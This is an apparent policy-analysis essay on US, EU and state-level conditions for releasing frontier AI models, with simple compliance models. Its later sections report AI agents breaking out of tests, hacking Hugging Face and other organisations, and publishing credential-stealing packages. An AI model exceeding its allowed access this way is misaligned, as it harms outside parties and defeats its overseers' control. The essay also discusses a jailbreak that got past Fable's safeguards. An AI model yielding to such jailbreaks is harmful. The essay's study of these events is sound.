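Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary about it on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

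The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day, a Friday. It barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

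The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the notice's two legal grounds. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

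Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated.

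The first concession came after two weeks of daily talks. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that more than 100 US institutions could use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable, the version with the stronger safeguards. Allowing the version with weaker safeguards first makes sense if the government mainly wanted to control who used the model, since it could vet 100 institutions but not the general public.

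### What Anthropic promised and what the government tested

Lutnick's letter of 30 June withdrew the controls and recorded three commitments by Anthropic. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, the company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity.

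Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described further steps. The company had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic also promised the government more access to future models, more information, and staff and computing power for joint research.

| Measure | Evidence when the controls ended |
|---|---|
| New classifier for the reported jailbreak | Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases; a government centre tested the old and new safeguards |
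| Finding and fixing security risks | Promise only |
| Agreeing release protocols and standards | Promise only, with terms still to be negotiated |
| Reporting malicious activity | Promise only; the government would often need Anthropic's own records to discover an omission |
| Early access to important new models and their safeguards | Promise only, but the government will know whether it has received them |
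| Staff and compute for joint research | Promise only, with no amounts stated |
| A shared voluntary standard for the industry | Promise only, and it depends on competitors |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards directly and had no reason to please Anthropic. But CAISI's verdict that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic's announcement, and a company is unlikely to quote a tester's reservations. The 99% figure also covers just one known technique. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities.

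Customers bear part of the burden, because the new classifier more often blocks harmless coding requests and passes them to an older model. The rest of the bargain probably put little burden on Anthropic. Under the acceptance test, a company that has lost its newest product would agree to a great deal to get it back, but the government got only one tested fix and some loosely worded promises. It may not have known what else to ask for. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argued that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know which safety standards a model had to meet to be approved.

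In the letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This threat gives Anthropic a continuing reason to comply, which companies often lack once a merger has closed. However, that reason is weaker because changed circumstances could bring the requirement back even if Anthropic complies.

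Let b be the chance that the controls return if Anthropic breaks a commitment, and h the chance that they return even if it keeps them all. If L is the loss that new controls would cause, and s is what Anthropic would save by breaking its word, it complies if

s ≤ (b − h) × L

Suppose new controls would cost Anthropic $1bn and b is 0.3. If a company that keeps its commitments is certain to avoid the controls, h is zero and Anthropic should spend up to $0.3bn on keeping them. If h is 0.2, because officials might act on a rumour or a change of mood, it should spend only up to $0.1bn. Clear criteria for imposing controls would lower h, which would strengthen deterrence as well as being fairer.

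### How OpenAI responded

On 25 June news outlets reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and first released the model to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was approving access customer by customer.

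OpenAI called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default. CAISI tested the model, and company staff met officials. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. The administration had already given it a green light, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks.

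The request had no legal force, but Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI agreed to it. Let t be the number of days that a company would lose by agreeing to a limited release. Let p be the chance that the government would otherwise force the model offline, T the length of such a shutdown, and k the damage from a day of shutdown relative to a day of limited release. The company should agree if

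t ≤ p × k × T

OpenAI's limited release lasted 13 days, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. If a day of shutdown were as harmful as a day of limited release (k = 1), OpenAI should have agreed only if it thought the chance of a forced shutdown if it refused was at least 72%. But a shutdown is more harmful per day, because it cuts off customers who already depend on the model, while a limited release brings in some revenue. If a day of shutdown is three times as harmful, a 24% chance is enough. OpenAI did not know either length in advance, and nobody could say then when Fable would return, which made refusing look even riskier.

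The logic is the same as when a food producer adopts safety measures to avoid regulation, except that here the threat came from a letter to a competitor. A congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026).

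### Was the shutdown justified?

The administration argued that the jailbreak exposed abilities too dangerous for general use. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials believed Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Officials were also worried about China. A few weeks earlier, the White House had learned that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to an earlier version of Mythos. The White House threatened export controls then, though a source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic withdrew the access without needing the threat.

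Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak had unlocked. It said Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to eight other models. Three less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If these results are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, while depriving people who repair software of a tool. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but others can easily repeat them. Spencer Fane also notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

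The government still had a reasonable argument. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos' abilities. A harmless jailbreak is some evidence that a harmful one exists. Comparing what Fable produced in one demonstration with what weaker models can produce does not measure that risk.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the safeguards work. Anthropic says it set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error, and that Amazon's technique got only requests within this margin past them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warned that withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. This seems overstated, because a government could limit such a strict standard to models with Mythos-level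 abilities. It would still need to say which models those are and how strong their safeguards must be.

The two sides also disagree about whether a milder step would have worked. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei dismissed the jailbreak as a minor risk and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. But they agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before ordering controls, so a company that receives such a request can no longer assume it is free to decline.

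Anthropic had also taken part in voluntary testing before the launch. It says that the US government, a British government institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and that the US government explicitly approved the release. If testing does not protect a company from a sudden shutdown, other developers have less reason to volunteer for it.

### Secret criteria and the risk of favouritism

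On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick which standards and evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other models in the same way, what would persuade it to lift the controls, and who would decide (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The 30 June letter did not answer these questions for future cases. Spencer Fane points out that it set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also gave no protection to Anthropic's customers, who had lost access without warning.

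Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. Skipping their review saved time but also left out the officials most likely to ask whether the evidence was good enough.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. A government can publish the threshold score, the deadline for a decision and the way to appeal while keeping the test questions secret, as it does with many professional examinations. There is a fair case for keeping the exact hacking tests secret, because developers who knew them could train their models to score just below the threshold.

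The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, worries mainly about abuse. It warns that officials could secretly demand that a model give politically convenient answers, or let only one party's national committee use a powerful new model before an election. It has no evidence that either has happened. Its suspicion is based largely on the administration's record, including the administration's fight with Anthropic over military use of Claude.

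Some of what officials said about Anthropic supports that suspicion. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix" if perfect protection against jailbreaks proved impossible. A safety regulator would normally refer to test results, but when Lutnick told Axios in September that he trusted Anthropic again, he said, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

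The government restricted OpenAI too, though it had not been fighting that company, which is evidence against simple retaliation against Anthropic. The shutdown was also short, and an administration that wanted revenge could have kept the controls for months. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, but this may be because Fable was already on sale when officials became worried and GPT-5.6 was not. The June controls probably began as a response to a security warning and became harsher because the government and Anthropic distrusted each other. Without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the public can test this explanation.

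### The September accord

By September both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems, and 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Each agreed to four steps, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) summarises:

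1. put controls on its frontier models;
2. monitor internally how those controls are working;
3. have an independent outside auditor assess them;
4. give a committee of its board the job of reviewing the results.

The companies also said they would work to stop their AI tools from hacking systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of these measures.

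| | Anthropic in June | OpenAI in June and July | The September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access at stake | Sale of two models | Public release of one model | None |
| What the firm gave | A new classifier and several promises | 13 days of public sales and, by Altman's account, many changes | Four steps, some already in place |
| Who checks | CAISI, for the safeguards | CAISI | An outside auditor |
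| If the firm falls short | The government can reimpose controls | The government could have imposed controls | No stated penalty |

Like Facebook's first privacy assessment, the accord's outside audit tests a company's own controls, so a company with modest controls could pass. But the FTC had to approve Facebook's assessor, and Facebook had signed an enforceable order.

A company that ignores the accord risks damaging its reputation and perhaps prompting a stricter law. Trump played down the risk of a law on the day of the signing by promising never to "stifle" AI, although the accord says it may later make sense to put the steps into law. The accord might also make a law less likely, as early self-regulation does in Fleckinger and Glachant's model. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation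 and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

Reputation does have some effect. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said that the company sometimes chose not to train a model. The government could also still use the export controls. A signatory that released a dangerous model would have to take that into account, even though the accord contains no such threat.

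### Putting release conditions into law

Anthropic and several of the administration's critics agree that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said it supported such a power if a statute made the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. This request was partly self-interested, since Anthropic had just lost sales to competitors whose models, according to Anthropic's own tests, could do the same things.

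The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting the president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

The main difficulty is speed, because requiring a hearing before every block would leave a dangerous model online in the meantime. Blocking models without any hearing, however, invites mistakes and abuse. A law could let officials block a model immediately, but have the block expire after, say, 14 days unless they persuaded a judge to extend it. That deadline would have fallen on June 26, when the department restored Mythos to chosen institutions but kept Fable offline without explanation. The department would have had to show a court why Fable, the better-protected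 version, was still too dangerous. The judge would need technical advisers and a way to hear classified evidence.

A smaller change would be to use existing export laws. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control covering every model that has them. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence. But the legal doubts about remote access would remain, and an export rule would be poorly suited to protecting Americans from models sold within the United States. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he did expect the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models.

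Amodei proposed a much broader law in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training and releases, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would fill a gap in the June order, which gives the government access for the 30 days before a planned release and so misses models that a developer uses only internally. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

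Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would hold back its rivals. Alcoa's support for climate legislation shows that this concern is reasonable. The concern is weaker if the law covers only the few developers with the most capable models, because Anthropic would then bear the burden of complying and smaller companies would not. The waiting period is easier to criticise because foreign developers could use those months to catch up, although it would not disadvantage American developers against each other.

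Any federal law will also have to settle what happens to state rules. A bipartisan draft from early June would create a national framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers would value that because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than many. Congress could therefore ask for firm release conditions in return. If Congress overrode the state laws first, it would have less to offer when negotiating those conditions.

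## The European Union: access to the market under the AI Act

The European Union (EU) published its conditions in advance, unlike the US government in its dispute over Fable. Under the 2024 AI Act, any company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document it, and developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale dangers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules or restrict sales of its model.

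### What developers must do

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties.

| Model | What its developer must do |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documents for regulators; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training material |
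| A model with systemic risk | All of the above; test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its data centres from attack |

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Belfield's licensing plan. As training methods improve, models below a fixed limit can become just as capable as those above it. The Commission can reduce this problem by adding such models individually or by changing the threshold. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk.

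The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The American scheme of June 2026 covers only hacking. But *Article 55*, which sets out the extra duties, does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A developer could run every test and still release a model that other experts would consider too dangerous, and the Commission would then have to argue that the developer's precautions were inadequate.

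### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign some chapters without the others. Kroet (2025) reports that about 26 companies were early signatories.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act's requirements. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026.

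A company that refuses to sign the code still has the same legal duties. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission has said that such a company can expect more scrutiny, Euronews (2025) reports. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory is following the code, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that leaves out a chapter, as xAI did, loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter.

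Let Cₛ be the cost of following the code, Cₐ the cost of proving compliance in another way, and R the amount by which signing reduces the fines a company expects to pay. It signs if

Cₛ − Cₐ ≤ R

If the code costs €60m to follow and the alternative costs €40m, the company should sign if signing lowers its expected fines by at least €20m. If its largest possible fine is €600m, reducing the chance of paying it by about 3.3 percentage points would be enough.

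This helps explain why companies signed a code that their own lobbyists had criticised. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reports that CCIA Europe, a trade group representing Amazon, Google and others, objected that the code was still disproportionate. Amazon and Google both signed within weeks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is overstated, since Meta refused and continued to operate in Europe. But the code is less voluntary than it looks, because the duties behind it are compulsory.

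xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was the easiest part to accept. Several leading developers already had safety policies and tested their models, so much of what it asked for probably cost them little. A developer whose data or copyright practices were open to challenge had more to lose from the other chapters.

### How the Commission can check and punish

The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to pass them.

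When appointing experts, the Commission must consider their ties to the developer, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Unlike Facebook's first privacy assessor, an evaluator under the AI Act works for the regulator and can examine the product directly.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can request safeguards, and under *Article 93* it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, but only if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The US Commerce Department did not have to identify any breach before it shut down Anthropic's models.

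A slower case gives the company more safeguards. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but each formal step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. Such a case could last as long as Meta's dispute with the FTC, so the emergency power matters most for a model that is dangerous now.

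The Commission's capacity is a more immediate limit. Its AI Office enforces these rules, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before the Commission's powers took effect. The Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, but it has to supervise developers that each employ thousands of people.

### The largest fine and the value of the market

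Under Article 101, the largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The €15m maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500m. A hypothetical developer that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and earns a 25% profit on them would make an annual EU profit equal to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €20bn a year |
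| EU revenue | €4bn a year |
| Profit on EU sales | €1bn a year |
| Largest fine | €0.6bn |

The fine is less than two months of EU revenue, or a little over seven months of EU profit. Rather than leave Europe, this company should accept conditions that cost it up to €1bn a year, or 5% of its worldwide revenue. In the earlier example, a developer with few government contracts would accept conditions costing up to 0.1% of its revenue to keep those contracts, a fiftieth of that share.

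The limit is lower if the company can use its resources elsewhere. A developer that is short of chips could serve American or Asian customers with the compute it now uses for Europeans. If this replaced half of its lost profit, it would accept costs of only €0.5bn a year.

Even a large fine may be too small to make the company keep to the conditions once it has accepted them. Suppose the company would save €0.2bn by skimping on safety tests, and the Commission has a one in four chance of discovering and punishing this. Even with the largest fine, the expected penalty would be only €0.15bn, so the company would cheat. If the penalty were a year without EU sales, the expected loss would be €0.25bn, so the company would comply.

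However, a sales ban would also hurt European businesses that have built products on the model, so the Commission will be more reluctant to impose a ban than a fine. In this example, a year-long ban deters cheating better than the largest fine only if the Commission is at least 60% as likely to impose the ban as the fine. A short ban on the company's newest model might be the most useful threat, because fewer customers would depend on it yet.

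### Would AI companies leave Europe?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI had recently lost access to the Italian market. In March, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

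Other companies have delayed products instead of leaving. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months after opening it to most of the world. Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 and launched a limited version in March 2025. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones. Meta went further with some of its open-weight Llama models, excluding companies based in the EU from the licence.

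These disputes mostly concerned data protection and competition law, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to safety duties, but they do show why delay is a more credible threat than departure. If a new product would add a quarter to the hypothetical developer's EU profit, delaying it for six months would cost about €0.13bn, while leaving the EU would cost €1bn every year and give the developer's European customers to competitors. When a company says it may withdraw, regulators should probably expect a late launch instead.

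A developer could also sell its ordinary models in Europe and keep its most dangerous one out. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed to share it in June 2026. The Act gave the AI Office a legal basis for some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to release it in the EU, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*. A model that a developer shares with a few American partners, or uses only for its own research, earns almost nothing in Europe, so the threat of losing the European market is weakest for some of the models that most need oversight.

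### The Brussels effect

EU conditions can still protect people elsewhere. A company that wants to sell in the EU must follow EU rules there, and it often follows them everywhere because running two versions of a product is more expensive. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. According to Bradford, it happens when the EU has a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, and when the company cannot avoid the rules by moving and cannot easily separate its European business from the rest.

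AI models only partly meet the last condition. Developers usually train and test a model once for the whole world, so if an EU duty leads them to find a dangerous ability, they know the model has it in the United States too. But they can easily respond differently in different markets. A company could add a stricter filter for European users, or release the model everywhere else first.

In 2022 Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted a limited Brussels effect for the AI Act, partly because companies could adapt many AI products to local rules. The draft he assessed lacked today's rules for general-purpose models, which are harder to split into regional versions than, say, a hiring tool. In 2024 the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu criticized the content of the rules the EU would export, rather than its power to export them. They argued that the Act treats AI mainly as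 a matter of product safety, so countries that copy it may import weak protection for fundamental rights.

American political pressure is a more serious threat to the effect. After the EU fined Google $1bn in July 2026 under its digital competition law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. If fining an American developer could cost European exporters far more than the fine brings in, the Commission has a reason to hesitate, which lowers u in the compliance test.

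### The first investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The European Commission was already talking to both companies when its powers under the AI Act took effect. By 1 September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

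OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

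The companies' best defence is that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release. This exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that probably doesn't help the Commission, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, not for laboratory tests that unintentionally extend beyond it.

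The Commission has three replies. The Act requires developers to assess risks that come from a model's development as well as its use, and this requirement would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's *General FAQ* also treats some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service to others. Finally, a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that it went on sale on 9 July, during the incident but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems.

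That last fact gives the Commission a way to investigate OpenAI without settling whether the Act covers purely internal models. The Commission would not have that option in a later case where every model involved was internal. Exempting such models is much harder to justify now that agents can attack outsiders during a test than it was when an unreleased model could do little damage.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. A hack that damages nothing physical may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of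 packages, some of which tried to steal passwords and other credentials.

LawAI suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions. This makes sense under the compliance test, because a developer that reports its own breach makes detection certain and will do so only if the penalty is small. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it discloses, or a developer could test carelessly and escape penalties by reporting each breach.

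The Commission may be able to secure safety commitments without a court ruling on what the research exemption covers. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and, in return, close the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic could promise to strengthen the barriers around their tests and promptly report any escape. Both might prefer this to years of litigation, as Madison River did when it settled without testing the FCC's authority in court.

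## OpenAI's restructuring: safety terms set by two attorneys general

The EU's power over OpenAI comes from its market, whereas California and Delaware had power over it in 2025 because OpenAI had begun as a charity and could not safely change its structure while they objected. They dropped their objections that October, after the company promised to let its nonprofit parent control safety decisions. Nine months later OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026.

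### What OpenAI wanted and why two states could stop it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary and was to receive any profit above a cap on investors' earnings.

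OpenAI later wanted to issue ordinary shares that had no cap on returns and that it could eventually sell to the public. In December 2024 it proposed a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business alone, while the nonprofit did charitable work in health care, education and science.

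California and Delaware both supervise charities, though neither licenses AI developers. California's attorney general is responsible for protecting charitable assets held in the state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Either official could have sued, arguing that the nonprofit was giving up its control for too little, and investors would not have known what their shares were worth until the case ended.

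Delaware's review lasted over a year, and the state hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025, five months before the review ended, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. This was its largest concession, made under pressure from both attorneys general. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, compares the final result with OpenAI's first plan and with the old structure.

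| | Old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus profits above the cap | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, and more if the company grows enough |

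The states' consent was probably worth tens of billions of dollars to OpenAI's other owners. The nonprofit's final stake of 26% was worth about $130bn, so the company was worth about $500bn. At that valuation, 26% was worth $35bn to $85bn more than the 9% to 19% that news reports had mentioned in January. If pressure from the two states explains even a tenth of the difference, the other owners gave up at least $3.5bn to get the deal approved. These figures are rough, because the January reports may have been wrong, and part of the increase may have compensated the nonprofit for losing its right to profits above the cap.

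The safety terms required very little of OpenAI by comparison. Most of them preserved powers the nonprofit already had, and the new duties mainly involved meetings, reports and one more director. Under the acceptance test, the states could probably have demanded much more.

### The California memorandum

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI recorded their agreement in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October. It calls the nonprofit's side of the arrangement a matter of control and oversight, and these are the paragraphs that matter most for safety:

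- **Paragraph 8:** on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- **Paragraphs 9 to 11:** the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can order precautions or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.
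- **Paragraph 18:** senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- **Paragraph 19:** the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a cut in the nonprofit's rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- **Paragraph 24:** a San Francisco court resolves disputes.

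The memorandum has no end date, and both sides must agree in writing to terminate it. Facebook's first privacy order, by contrast, was to last 20 years.

The committee's power to halt a release is unusually strong on paper, because the committee can stop a model that violates no rule. The committee also works inside the organisation, so it can see evidence that a regulator might take months to obtain.

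But the memorandum leaves out much of what would make these promises enforceable. It states no penalties, requires no outside safety audit and sets no measurable standard that a model must meet. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the corporate changes that require 21 days' notice, and releasing a dangerous model doesn't require any notice.

| Promise | How California could learn of a breach |
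|---|---|
| Appoint a second director who serves only the nonprofit | Read the public lists of directors |
| Publish a yearly report on the mission | Notice that no report has appeared |
| Preserve the committee's authority | Compare its contract with any later changes, which OpenAI must disclose |
| Ignore profit when deciding on safety | Obtain internal records or testimony about directors' motives |
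| Keep reducing risks to teenagers and others | Hard to establish, because the memorandum does not say how much reduction is enough |

The promises closest to safety are the hardest to check, while the easiest are about how the company is organised. Paragraph 8, like Live Nation's promise not to retaliate against venues, is hard to check because a breach depends on motive. Directors who want to release a model for commercial reasons can nearly always find a safety argument for it too, such as the value of learning from real users.

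The lack of a stated penalty also makes L small in the compliance test. Suppose OpenAI saved $50m a year by ignoring one of its promises, and California sued and won after two years. If the court only ordered OpenAI to keep the promise from then on, the company would still have saved $100m, minus its legal costs. Breaking the promise again would be much riskier, because OpenAI would be defying a court. Under a consent decree, even the first violation would defy a court, but the memorandum is only an agreement between the two parties.

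OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, a promise that has little to do with safety or charity. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists it among the California attorney general's main achievements. The promise helps the state keep its authority over the company, but it also brings jobs and taxes. An official who negotiates for both safety and jobs may accept less of one to get more of the other.

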